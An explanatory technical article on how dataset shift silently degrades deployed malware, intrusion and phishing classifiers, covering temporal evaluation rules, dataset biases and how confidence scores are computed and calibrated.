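# Dataset shift in deployed security classifiers, and whether confidence scores can warn of it

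## Dataset shift and silent failure in security classifiers

A security classifier is a program that sorts items, such as software files, network connections or requests to a language model, into harmless and harmful. Developers fit the sorting rule to a training set, a collection of past examples with known labels, and then run it on new items whose labels are unknown. Dataset shift is any difference between the distribution that the training examples come from and the one that the new items come from. It eventually occurs for most security classifiers, because attackers change their tools, ordinary software changes, and customers in different countries run different programs.

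Dataset shift can raise a classifier's error rate without any visible sign. In *Can We Leverage Predictive Uncertainty to Detect Dataset Shift and Adversarial Examples*, a study of Android malware detectors, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2021) describe models that degrade "without users' notice". One proposed remedy is to use the confidence score that the classifier already produces for each verdict as a warning. Whether confidence drops when errors increase depends a good deal on the kind of shift, so the kinds need exact definitions.

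### The classifier and its error measures

The running example is malware (malicious software) detection. In the set-up that Li and colleagues use, a program turns each Android app into a list of numbers, its features, written $x$. In one common scheme, each number is 1 or 0 and shows whether the app has a certain property, such as a request for a particular permission. A neural network takes $x$ and estimates the probability that the app is malicious. The label $y$ is 1 for malicious and 0 for benign. The detector outputs 1 if the estimate reaches a threshold, here 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that its estimates fit the labels in the training set.

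Four measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate but also lowers recall. Antivirus companies try hard to keep the false positive rate low. In *Towards more realistic evaluations*, Botacin and Gomes put the accepted level at around 1% or less, since a customer whose legitimate program gets blocked may well uninstall the product.

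Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide when most files are benign. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, trained and tested a linear classifier on two collections of Android apps. Both held the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, but the 1,000 malicious apps came from Chinese app markets in one collection and from Google Play in the other. With the Drebin feature set, accuracy was only slightly lower on the second collection (0.980, against 0.994 on the first), but recall was much lower (0.846, against 0.964). The web address play.google.com was among the five strongest signs of a benign app, so the classifier had partly learned where an app came from, which doesn't help it detect malware that arrives through Google Play.

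### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives the probability of meeting an item with features $x$ and label $y$ together. Write $p_s$ for the distribution in training and $p_t$ for the one in use. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any case where $p_s(x,y) \neq p_t(x,y)$. The rules of probability allow two equivalent ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

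$$p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each pattern of features occurs, whatever its label, and $p(y|x)$ is how likely an item with that pattern is to be malicious. In the other factorization, $p(y)$ is the proportion of each class and $p(x|y)$ is the distribution of features within a class. In each kind of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in the same factorization stays the same.

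**Covariate shift** is a change in $p(x)$ while $p(y|x)$ stays the same. In *Transcending TRANSCEND*, Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) give the example of apps calling certain operating-system functions more or less often over the years. Covariate shift can raise the error rate even when the classifier's rule is still the best possible one. In a toy example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, the inputs form two clusters, centred at −2 and 2 on a line, and the probability of class 1 at point $x$ is $1/(1+e^{-x/0.2})$. An item at $x=2$ belongs to the less likely class about once in 22,000 times. The clusters then move inwards to −1 and 1. Under the same formula, an item at $x=1$ belongs to the less likely class about once in 150 times.

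**Label shift** is a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x|y)$ stays the same. For example, if a criminal group starts distributing more of its existing malware, malware makes up a larger share of incoming files, but the malicious files look the same as before.

**Concept shift** is a change in $p(y|x)$. Barbero and colleagues give the example of a new malware family (a group of programs with common code or behaviour) that the chosen features cannot distinguish from benign apps. A feature pattern that used to indicate a benign app now often indicates a malicious one. Retraining on the same features can only trade misses against false alarms for that pattern, so fixing the problem requires new features.

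Label shift, like concept shift, changes $p(y|x)$, as González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) point out in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*. Suppose a pattern is nine times as common among malicious files as among benign ones. If 10% of files are malicious, the odds that a file with this pattern is malicious are $9 \times 10/90$, or even, so the probability is 50%. If 1% are malicious, the odds are $9 \times 1/99$ and the probability is about 8%. Malicious and benign files each look the same as before, but a classifier that still reports 50% is now badly miscalibrated. Defining concept shift as any change in $p(y|x)$ would therefore include almost every label shift. Moreno-Torres and colleagues exclude these cases by requiring that $p(x)$ stay fixed in concept shift. A looser and more useful convention reserves the term for changes in $p(y|x)$ that the class proportions do not explain.

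They also link covariate shift to problems where the features determine the label, and label shift to problems where the label produces the features, as a disease produces symptoms. Malware fits neither causal direction very well. Its author's intention shapes the code, but the dataset label comes from a person or scanner inspecting that code.

### Why real cases mix the kinds

Suppose a new family of banking malware appears. The malicious class now contains new patterns, so $p(x|y)$ has changed, which rules out pure label shift. The overall mix of inputs $p(x)$ has also changed, and the proportion of malware probably has too. If the family's patterns never occurred in the training period, one can argue that such files would always have counted as malicious, so $p(y|x)$ has not changed and the case is covariate shift.

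An unchanged $p(y|x)$ doesn't help in practice, because a network learns only an estimate of it from the regions where it had examples. Elsewhere the network extrapolates, and the extrapolation can be wrong even though the true probability hasn't changed. González and colleagues discuss this situation, in which regions that training barely covered become common in use. They cite Dirk Tasche's theoretical result about a method that estimates the share of positive items by averaging a classifier's probabilities. For the method to withstand covariate shift, the distribution in use should be absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, meaning that any region with some probability in use must have had some probability in training. A new malware family can break this condition, which González and colleagues consider hard, perhaps impossible, to verify in practice.

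These categories can overlap. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, notes that the covariate and label shift assumptions can both hold when the features fully determine the label. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) states that, under its assumptions, the two kinds of shift can't be distinguished from data alone. This matters because they require different corrections. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports criticism that each assumption is too narrow on its own, and analyses a broader form of shift that includes both as special cases.

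An attacker who works around a classifier can introduce any kind of shift, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe, and has no reason to hold one factor fixed. Benign software also changes, with new functions and new versions of the operating system, though *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) treats malware as the class that changes more. *ADAPT* used proxies to measure covariate and concept shift over the first year of testing on two Android datasets, and both proxies grew month by month. The proxy for concept shift compares a trained network's internal representations of old and new files without measuring how often each pattern is malicious, so it is weak evidence that $p(y|x)$ in particular had changed. The measured shifts were larger in the Drebin dataset, but the fall in detection followed them more consistently in the other dataset, APIGraph, which suggests that the size of a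 shift is not a reliable measure of the damage.

Benchmarks can separate some kinds of shift artificially. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Graph-Based Android Malware Classification* (Tran, Said and colleagues, 2025) uses one test set of new variants of known families and another of families absent from training. It reports performance drops of up to 45% on unseen variants for classifiers with over 94% accuracy on the usual test.

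Security researchers have mostly stopped naming the kinds of shift separately. Barbero and colleagues and Alam and colleagues both call every shift over time "concept drift", explaining that the effects are hard to disentangle. Li and colleagues prefer "dataset shift" as the broader term. Other usages are more likely to mislead. In *FARM* (2026), "label drift" means the arrival of new malware families and "covariate drift" means change within a class. In *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps gathered over many years, "label drift" means that antivirus engines revise their verdict on the same file. Neither is label shift as defined above. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) makes a useful distinction between research on malware evolution, which studies the changes themselves, and research on drift, which studies how those changes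 affect a model's performance.

### The same detector at two malware rates

Pure label shift is the easiest kind to follow with numbers. The classifier stays the same and so does the appearance of each class, so recall and the false positive rate stay the same too. Only precision moves. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a share $p$ of malicious files,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$$

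Take a detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and give it 10,000 files.

| | 10% malicious | 1% malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 1,000 | 100 |
| Detected | 950 | 95 |
| Missed | 50 | 5 |
| Benign files flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 91% | 49% |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 99.0% |

From the left column to the right, the share of alerts that are false rises from about one in twelve to more than half, while accuracy improves slightly. Both columns are realistic. In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) collected estimates of the malicious share of Android apps ranging from about 6% to 16%, and used 10% in their own experiments. According to Arp and colleagues, the chance that somebody installs malware is usually much lower than the share in experiments. A company that tests its detector on a collection of apps and then ships it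 to phones could therefore easily move from the left column towards the right. The harmful share can be even smaller in network intrusion detection.

If nothing else has changed, the company can work out the new malware share without any new labels. The share of files flagged is $q = rp + f(1-p)$, which is 10.4% in the left column and 1.94% in the right. Solving for the malware share gives $p = (q-f)/(r-f)$, a standard correction that González and colleagues describe. When 1.94% of files are flagged, the formula gives a malware share of 1%, but this is valid only if recall is still 95%.

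### How failure stays silent

The detector can also fail while malware stays at 10% of the files. For example, a new malware family may replace most of the old ones. Its code is disguised, and its feature patterns are rare or absent in the network's training data.

The network still returns a label. Its last step converts its output to a score between 0 and 1, and no score is reserved for files unlike anything in the training data. Most of the new files score below the threshold and pass as benign. If recall drops from 95% to 10.4%, for example, the detector flags 104 of the 1,000 malicious files and misses 896. It also still flags 90 benign files by mistake, for a total of 194 alerts.

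A healthy detector facing 1% malware also raises 194 alerts, of which 95 are correct and 99 are false. The same alert count could therefore mean that attackers have become less active or that the detector has nearly stopped working. In both cases, the correction formula gives an estimate of 1% malware if it uses the old recall. Checking the alerts by hand hardly helps, since precision is 49% with the healthy detector and 54% with the failing one. These figures were chosen to match, but any fall in recall that leaves it above the false positive rate would produce the same number of alerts as some fall in the amount of malware.

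The two cases differ in the files that raised no alert. Of these 9,806 files, five are malicious in the healthy case and 896 in the failing case. In the failing case, a random check of 100 unflagged files would find about nine pieces of malware and reveal the fault, provided somebody could establish the true labels quickly.

Usually nobody can tell right away that a security classifier is failing, because true labels arrive late. They come from human analysts and from sandboxes, which are isolated machines that run a file and record what it does. Botacin and Gomes stress that both have limited capacity, so files wait in queues. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) cites delays of ten days to more than two years before researchers treat a label as settled. It also cites measurements in which antivirus engines took about 19 days to detect most threats. Labels also change after they arrive,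 as LAMDA documents. An early "benign" label from the antivirus engines may repeat the classifier's mistake.

Delayed labels disable the most common kind of drift alarm, which watches the error rate. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) describes such alarms as being of limited use for malware because they need true labels immediately. Botacin and Gomes measured the effect of delay by replaying the Drebin apps in order of first appearance, in 250 steps of 500 apps, and retraining the classifier whenever an alarm based on its errors went off. Their measure, exposure, counts a malicious app again at every step at which it remains undetected, because it continues to threaten users. Retraining with immediate labels cut exposure roughly in half. With one of their two alarms, a delay of 81 steps raised exposure by 50% compared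 with immediate labels, and at longer delays retraining brought no benefit. The result comes from one dataset, and it can't be converted into a tolerable number of weeks because the steps count apps rather than days, but it is hard to doubt that delayed labels increase exposure. *On the impact of industrial delays when mitigating distribution drifts* examines the same problem in real financial systems, where both labelling and releasing a retrained model take time.

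Some ways of coping with scarce labels hide the failure further. Botacin and Gomes describe how a company that cannot run every file in a sandbox may start with the files that the classifier labeled with low confidence. A malicious file classified as benign with high confidence then goes to the back of the queue. Other systems retrain on pseudo-labels, which are the classifier's own predictions treated as true. Pseudo-labels helped under mild delays in Botacin and Gomes's experiments, where a separate classifier supplied them. But Alam and colleagues describe how wrong pseudo-labels can reinforce themselves, a process known as self-poisoning.

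Customer complaints do not fill the gap because they are mostly about false alarms. A customer whose accounting program is wrongly blocked will call the vendor the same morning, but the victim of a well-made spying program may never learn of it. If anything, these complaints encourage the vendor to raise the threshold and miss more malware. Meanwhile, the operator's dashboard shows the usual file volume and processing time, few complaints, and a number of alerts that a quiet month would explain. Each of the 896 misses is a silent failure, a wrong prediction made with enough confidence that it triggers neither an alarm nor a review.

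Confidence scores are attractive here because they come with every verdict and need no labels. People want two different warnings from them. The first is that a single verdict is doubtful and should be withheld while an analyst examines the file. In the example, this would require most of the 896 missed files to score lower than most of the 8,910 benign files that the detector passed correctly. The second is that the error rate across the whole stream has probably risen, because average confidence has dropped this week, and that it is time to pay for labels or retrain. This warning could work even if the scores didn't identify a single bad file, as long as their average fell in step with accuracy. Scores could also rank the files well but be useless for monitoring the stream, because they stayed close to 1 throughout.

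## How fast security classifiers degrade on later data

A warning from confidence scores is useful only if error rates rise after deployment, and the speed of the rise determines how early the warning must come. Researchers measure that speed by training a classifier on the older files in a dated collection, then testing it, unchanged, on the newer files, period by period. The results range from a slight decline in performance over nine months to a detector that at first missed under 2% of malware and later missed most of it. Much of this spread comes from how researchers assembled the test data.

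### Why random splits inflate results

Malware researchers have often used ten-fold cross-validation, which ignores dates. They shuffle the whole collection, split it into ten parts, train on nine and test on the tenth, then repeat until each part has been the test set. Malware comes in families, so after shuffling, nearly every family in the test part also has members in the training parts. But families that first appear after a deployed classifier was trained have no members in its training data.

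Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues measured the resulting inflation in 2019, in the first version of TESSERACT, the evaluation framework that Kan and colleagues later extended. They rebuilt two published detectors and trained and tested them on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin is a linear classifier that uses app properties such as permissions and web addresses, while MaMaDroid uses statistics on which functions call which. Under cross-validation, Drebin reached an F1 of 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the following two years, Drebin reached 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

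*Better Call Graphs* (2025) found a similar gap in the harder task of identifying the type of malware. Average accuracy across its methods was 74.93% with a random split of the apps and 56.36% with a split by date.

### The TESSERACT rules

TESSERACT sets three rules for a fair replay. Every training file must be older than every test file. Benign and malicious files in each test period must come from the same stretch of time. The share of malware in the test set must match the share expected in use, which TESSERACT puts at 10% for Android.

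The second rule is needed because a classifier can learn to tell new apps from old ones instead of benign apps from malicious ones. If the benign apps are newer than the malware, the classifier can treat a call to a recently introduced Android function as a sign that an app is benign. With periods mismatched in this way, Drebin scored 0.77 and MaMaDroid 0.65, well above their scores in the fair replay.

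Breaking the third rule can hide the decline. When the training and test sets both contained 90% malware, Drebin had an F1 of 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96 when trained on older data and tested on newer data, compared with 0.98 and 0.97 under cross-validation. These scores mean little, because a program that flags every file would have an F1 of 0.95 on such a test set, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1.

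To summarise a replay in one number, TESSERACT uses the area under time, or AUT. This is the average of the monthly scores (usually F1), with the first and last months counted at half weight. For scores $s_1$ to $s_N$ over $N$ months,

$$\text{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}s_N}{N-1}$$

Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would give an AUT of 0.7, and so would three months at a constant 0.7. AUT therefore measures how well a detector did over a period, not how quickly it got worse. Over 24 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32. A neural network using Drebin's features, now usually called DeepDrebin, had 0.64. Drebin was better than the network for the first few months, although cross-validation had made the two look about equal throughout. In the extended version, Kan and colleagues found that even retrained classifiers may perform unevenly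 over time, so retraining does not fully solve the problem.

### Two datasets that follow the rules and disagree

The rules turned out to be insufficient. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two respected Android datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, over the years they share, 2014 to 2018. Both follow all three rules and are similar in size (241,611 and 259,230 apps). The paper used Drebin, DeepDrebin and three other detectors. MalScan treats an app as a graph of function calls, RAMDA is a neural network that concentrates on permissions and sensitive functions, and HCC uses malware family labels in training to separate the classes better. The table gives each detector's AUT when trained on one year and tested on the next, averaged over four pairs of years.

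| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| MalScan | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HCC | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Changing the dataset shifts every score by 0.16 to 0.20, while switching among the three best detectors shifts scores by at most 0.03. If a paper compared a new detector's score on APIGraph with an old detector's score on Transcendent, the difference would therefore come mostly from the datasets.

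Part of the explanation is family overlap, the share of malware in the test set whose family already occurred in the training set. With 2014 as the training year, overlap fell steadily through 2018 in Transcendent, as new families replaced old ones, but showed no clear trend in APIGraph. The two datasets thus contain quite different amounts of drift, even though they cover Android apps from the same years.

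Chow and colleagues trace such differences to five choices that the TESSERACT rules leave open. The first is which date to assign to an app. Transcendent uses the creation date stored in the app's code. Attackers can easily change this date, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. APIGraph uses the date when somebody first submitted the app to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. For malware published on Google Play in 2023, these submission dates matched the real upload dates no better than random dates did.

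Another problem with creation dates is that old malware comes back. Chow and colleagues redrew the Transcendent sample with the same settings from AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps, once as the archive stood in 2019 and once as it stood in 2025. The 2025 samples had higher family overlap in 2017 and 2018. So the amount of drift researchers find for 2017 depends partly on the year they collect the data. Chow and colleagues recommend using the date of upload to the market instead.

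AUT also depends on the training year. On Transcendent, MalScan had an AUT of 0.42 when trained on data from 2015 and 0.83 when trained on data from 2017. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck and propose reporting A-AUT, the mean and standard deviation of AUT over successive training years. The table above shows these means.

App markets have an even larger effect. In APIGraph, nearly all benign apps come from Google Play, while 82% of the malware appears in VirusShare, a malware archive. Chow and colleagues tested the effect of this difference in an experiment without time order. HCC had an F1 of 0.81 when trained and tested on Google Play apps, and 0.26 when tested on apps from other markets. When benign apps came from one source and malware from the other, its F1 rose to 0.94, but it fell to 0.08 when the test set swapped the sources. Arp and colleagues had shown the same kind of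 shortcut with Drebin's features, but here it accounts for nearly all of the detector's apparent skill.

The fourth choice is the labelling threshold. Researchers usually label an app malicious if a minimum number of VirusTotal engines flag it, and discard apps with fewer flags. The minimum is 15 engines for APIGraph and four for Transcendent. A high threshold tends to keep the malware that is easiest to recognise. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT over the last 18 months dropped from 0.84 to 0.68. Changing the threshold made no statistically clear difference on Transcendent, so the threshold alone can't explain the gap between the datasets.

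The last choice is the sample size, which neither these two datasets nor any other justifies. Chow and colleagues found 42 Android malware datasets in 527 papers and reported that 40 of them, or 95%, broke three or more of their five recommendations. The two exceptions were Transcendent and TESSERACT's own dataset. Researchers ignored the type of date in 33 datasets and had tried different training years on only seven. The recommendations are Chow and colleagues' own, and some are strict, such as a threshold of exactly two engines, so the 95% reflects how rarely researchers considered these choices rather than how many published results are wrong.

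### Hypercube

Chow and colleagues then followed their own advice in building a dataset called Hypercube. It contains only Google Play apps, ordered by upload date from 2021 to 2023, and uses a threshold of two engines. They calculated the smallest statistically representative samples of benign and malicious apps separately, then raised the number of benign apps to nine times the number of malicious ones, giving 19,645 malicious and 176,805 benign apps.

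All five detectors do badly on Hypercube. HCC has an A-AUT of 0.46, DeepDrebin 0.44, Drebin 0.43, MalScan 0.35 and RAMDA 0.27, which is 0.21 to 0.30 below their scores on Transcendent. The detectors scored between 0.55 and 0.61 on a version with the same amount of malware but far fewer benign apps, where 42% of the files were malicious. The realistic class ratio therefore accounts for much of the difficulty. A low average doesn't show whether a detector got worse during the test period or was poor from the first month, so these scores alone are not evidence of fast decline. Later work has used Hypercube to track detectors' confidence month by month.

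### Twelve years of Android apps and one year of Windows files

*LAMDA* covers a much longer period, with 1,008,381 apps from 2013 to 2025, excluding 2015. About 37% are malicious, from 1,380 named families, and over 150,000 further samples have no family label. An app counts as malicious if at least four VirusTotal engines flag it and as benign if none do. The main experiment trained four kinds of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, keeping the final month of each year for the first test. These are the results for LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees.

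| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The first row slightly overstates the detector's performance, because the test apps from the end of 2013 are older than the training apps from 2014. Still, the detector went from catching nearly all malware to catching about a third, and these misses account for the entire decline. Because it also raised fewer false alarms, an operator would have seen fewer alerts and fewer complaints over the same period.

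The decline was also uneven, with F1 falling sharply between 2016 and 2017, partly recovering from 2019 to 2022, and falling again between 2023 and 2024. Some of this pattern may be an artefact. LAMDA aims for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps each year, but malware was scarce for 2017 and from 2023 onwards, and a smaller share of malware lowers F1 by itself. The rise in missed malware is real, but the timing of the drops is less certain. In a comparable test on APIGraph, the F1 of LightGBM trained on 2012 data fell from 86.0% in 2013 to 66.8% in 2014, then stayed near 68% through 2018.

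Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues released 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign Windows files in *BODMAS*. Each month from August 2019 to September 2020, they drew malware at random from a security company's database, and the company's analysts maintained the labels for 581 families. They used the files to test classifiers trained on older public datasets, including two that came pre-trained on SOREL-20M, a collection of nearly 20 million files that ends in April 2019. They set each classifier's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on older files.

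| Test month | F1, decision trees | F1, neural network | False positive rate, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older files (validation) | 98.8% | 98.0% | 0.10% |
| October 2019 | 97.7% | 94.8% | 0.31% |
| February 2020 | 95.7% | 93.2% | 6.68% |
| June 2020 | 98.9% | 96.7% | 0.43% |
| September 2020 | 95.7% | 82.9% | 0.13% |

Fourteen months after its training data ended, the network still performed nearly as well as it had on the older files. It then lost 14 points in three months, while the decision trees, trained on the same collection, lost three. An average monthly rate of decline would therefore not match any actual month. Malware makes up between a third and three-fifths of the files in the test months, so F1 would be lower on a typical company's files, where malware is rarer.

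Training data also made a difference. A classifier trained mostly on packed files, whose code is compressed or encrypted, never exceeded 86% in any month and fell to 47% in August 2020.

### Network intrusions

An intrusion detector classifies flows, which summarize network connections with details such as duration and packet counts. Published accuracies on public datasets often exceed 99%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) identifies random splits as a major reason. One attack campaign, such as a long series of password guesses, can produce many closely related flows, and shuffling puts some in the training set and others in the test set. Malware families cause the same problem in malware data.

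Campos re-tested standard models by holding out whole campaigns and training on one dataset and testing on another. Models that only separate attacks from normal traffic often kept acceptable overall scores, but those that also had to name the attack frequently missed the rarer kinds. Models transferred poorly even between closely related datasets. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which four classifiers fell from near-perfect accuracy to chance on variants of their training dataset.

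Such transfer tests change the network as well as the date, so they can't isolate the effect of time. Performance can also drop because the datasets have few features in common. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), the two datasets shared only seven features, so the models had less information in the transfer test than in the ordinary one.

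*Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) replays the UGR16 internet traffic dataset in time order and compares sets of features without updating the model. At the last test interval, the paper's measure of retained performance was 0.38 with ordinary flow features, 0.52 with features that describe groups of connected machines, and 0.60 with features selected for stability. The selection happens before training. It adds up how much each feature changes from one period to the next and how far it has moved from its starting point, so that features that drift slowly and steadily don't count as stable. The performance measure is specific to this paper and the data come from one source, so the ranking of the feature sets is more informative than the exact values.

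### Phishing

Phishing detectors seem to decline more slowly. *HTMLPhish* (2019) reported that accuracy fell from 98% on its original data to 93% on newly collected web pages, and concluded that the system could run for at least two months without retraining. *Phishing the Phishers with SpecularNet* (2026) reported a loss of about 10% on sites from January 2026, when the training data were nearly five years old. The detector in *PP3D* (2025) still caught 97.8% of scam pages from a later collection, at a false positive rate of 1%. *PhishingHook* (2025) tested detection of fraudulent programs on the Ethereum blockchain over nine later months and found only a slight decline, with AUTs from 0.79 to 0.89. One possible reason is that a phishing page has to resemble the page it imitates, which limits how much the attacker can change.

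Some of these results may understate how much classifiers degrade. *AURA* (2026), a detector for phishing emails, had an F1 of 0.986 on data like its training set and 0.950 on a test with phishing emails from 2015 to 2025, with 0.925 for 2025 alone. The legitimate emails in this test came from the archive of Enron, which went bankrupt in 2001. The two classes are more than a decade apart, which breaks TESSERACT's second rule, and the detector may have benefited from telling old emails from new ones.

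In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) controlled the dates much more carefully. They collected about 617,000 web pages between July 2024 and December 2025 and tested the models only on pages collected after the training pages. They also removed test pages that closely resembled a training page, because phishers often build sites from ready-made kits. The models still did very well on this later data, in which 46% of pages were phishing.

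Performance collapsed only when Dalton and colleagues lowered the share of pages that were phishing. With the best model's threshold set to catch 90% of phishing pages, precision was 97% when that share was 24%, 54% at 1%, and 9% at 0.05%. Over a year and a half, a realistic class ratio lowered the reported performance far more than the passage of time did.

### What causes the decline

New malware families are the best-documented cause. Family overlap falls in the dataset where detectors do worse, and Yang and colleagues link the rise in missed malware to previously unseen families. A 2023 study by Theo Chow and colleagues, summarised in *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, provides more direct evidence. They compared an old model with models trained on parts of the later data to identify which families caused the lost performance.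 Benign apps had very little effect.

Known malware families also change. Malware developers fix bugs and add functions, compilers and code libraries get new versions, and attackers disguise the code by packing or encrypting it. It is less clear how much these changes matter. An older study cited in the same summary found no significant drift within a small number of families. *LAMDA* examined ten families that appear in almost every year. Most kept fairly stable features, but a few, including one called umpay, changed abruptly around 2017 and 2018.

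Changes in benign software show up as false alarms. On Android these changes appear minor, since the false positive rate on LAMDA fell over the years. On BODMAS, however, the neural network flagged about 247 of 3,703 benign files (6.68%) in February 2020, when its threshold should have allowed about four. By March the rate was back at 0.35%. The decision trees trained on SOREL-20M had a similar spike, but those trained on another dataset, Ember, did not. Presumably an unusual batch of legitimate programs resembled what the neural network and the SOREL-20M trees had learned to treat as malware.

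Fragile features, whose link to the label is temporary, make this degradation worse. One example is the name of an app market. LAMDA also identified the 100 features that contributed most to predictions in each month. Lists from consecutive months shared only about 18 features, though part of this turnover is probably noise because the calculation used just 100 test apps per month. In Michel and colleagues' replay, changing only the features made a large difference to how much performance fell.

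If a replay reports only F1, its results can combine the effects of all these causes with the effect of label shift, a change in the class ratio. Label shift can't have caused LAMDA's loss of recall.

### What a replay cannot show

The labels in these malware datasets come mostly from antivirus engines. An app that no engine flags counts as benign, so if new malware gets past both the engines and the classifier, the replay counts the classifier's verdict as correct. Waiting helps somewhat because the engines' verdicts settle after about a year, which is why TESSERACT left out more recent apps. But malware that no engine ever detects stays labeled benign. The datasets also drop apps on which the engines disagree. In AndroZoo, a threshold of four engines removes more than half of the apps that at least one engine flags. The removed apps probably include many of the hard cases, and a deployed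 detector still has to classify them.

Sampling also affects the measured drift, and careful design can't fully remove this effect. Hypercube's 10% malware share is based on a 2019 estimate, and Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their method may leave out rare families. LAMDA selected its 4,561 features from a vocabulary that covers all its years, including features a developer in 2014 could not have known to use.

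A classifier's performance curve can be flat because the data cover too little time. *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (2026) tested an encrypted-traffic classifier on the last six days of a four-week collection, and the classifier's score rose from 0.768 to 0.791. The paper withdraws any claim of resistance to drift because drift could not have appeared in so short a time.

Finally, the attackers in a replay were trying to evade the security products of their time and had never encountered the classifier that researchers later trained on the data. Once a company deploys a detector, attackers can test their files against it and keep changing them until it misses them, so detection could decline faster in use than in a replay.

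## How confidence scores are computed and judged

Researchers compute confidence scores by methods ranging from a simple formula applied to the network's final output to comparisons with hundreds of labelled files. They judge the scores on calibration, which is how closely the scores match the observed frequency of correct verdicts, and on ranking quality, which is how consistently wrong verdicts get lower scores than correct ones. Even perfectly calibrated scores can be useless for separating wrong verdicts from correct ones.

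### From raw outputs to probabilities

The last layer of a malware detector produces a raw number $z$, the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function turns it into a probability of malware, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of zero gives 50%. A network that distinguishes $K$ classes produces one logit per class, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

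$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With two classes, softmax gives the same result as a sigmoid applied to the difference between the two logits.

The most common confidence score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the predicted class. Another is predictive entropy, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, which measures uncertainty in bits. With two classes it is 1 when both are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. Here are three files from a detector with a single logit:

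| Logit | Probability of malware | Verdict | Maximum softmax probability | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88.1% | Malicious | 88.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 55.0% | Malicious | 55.0% | 0.99 |
| −5.0 | 0.7% | Benign | 99.3% | 0.06 |

For a two-class detector, maximum probability and entropy rank files in the same order of confidence, because entropy always falls as the maximum probability rises. With three classes the rankings can differ. The probabilities (50%, 50%, 0%) and (50%, 25%, 25%) have the same maximum, but their entropies are 1 and 1.5 bits.

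Rounding can also make the most confident verdicts tie in a ranking, because in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic a logit above about 17 gives a probability of exactly 1. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) avoids this by computing uncertainty directly from the logits, as $2/(1+e^{|z_1-z_0|})$. For linear classifiers such as Drebin, which produce no probabilities, it uses the distance from the decision boundary.

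Neural networks tend to be overconfident. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) compares a small 5-layer image classifier with a modern 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence was close to its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but much too confident. The paper attributes this to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, which keeps falling as confidence rises even after the network classifies nearly every training example correctly. A large network has enough capacity to keep lowering the loss this way for a long time.

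### Temperature scaling

The simplest correction divides every logit by a constant $T$, the temperature, before the sigmoid or softmax. This doesn't change the verdicts, but a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. At $T=2$, for example, the file with a logit of 2 drops from 88.1% to 73.1%. Developers train the network first, then choose the $T$ that makes the probabilities best fit a validation set of labelled files kept out of training.

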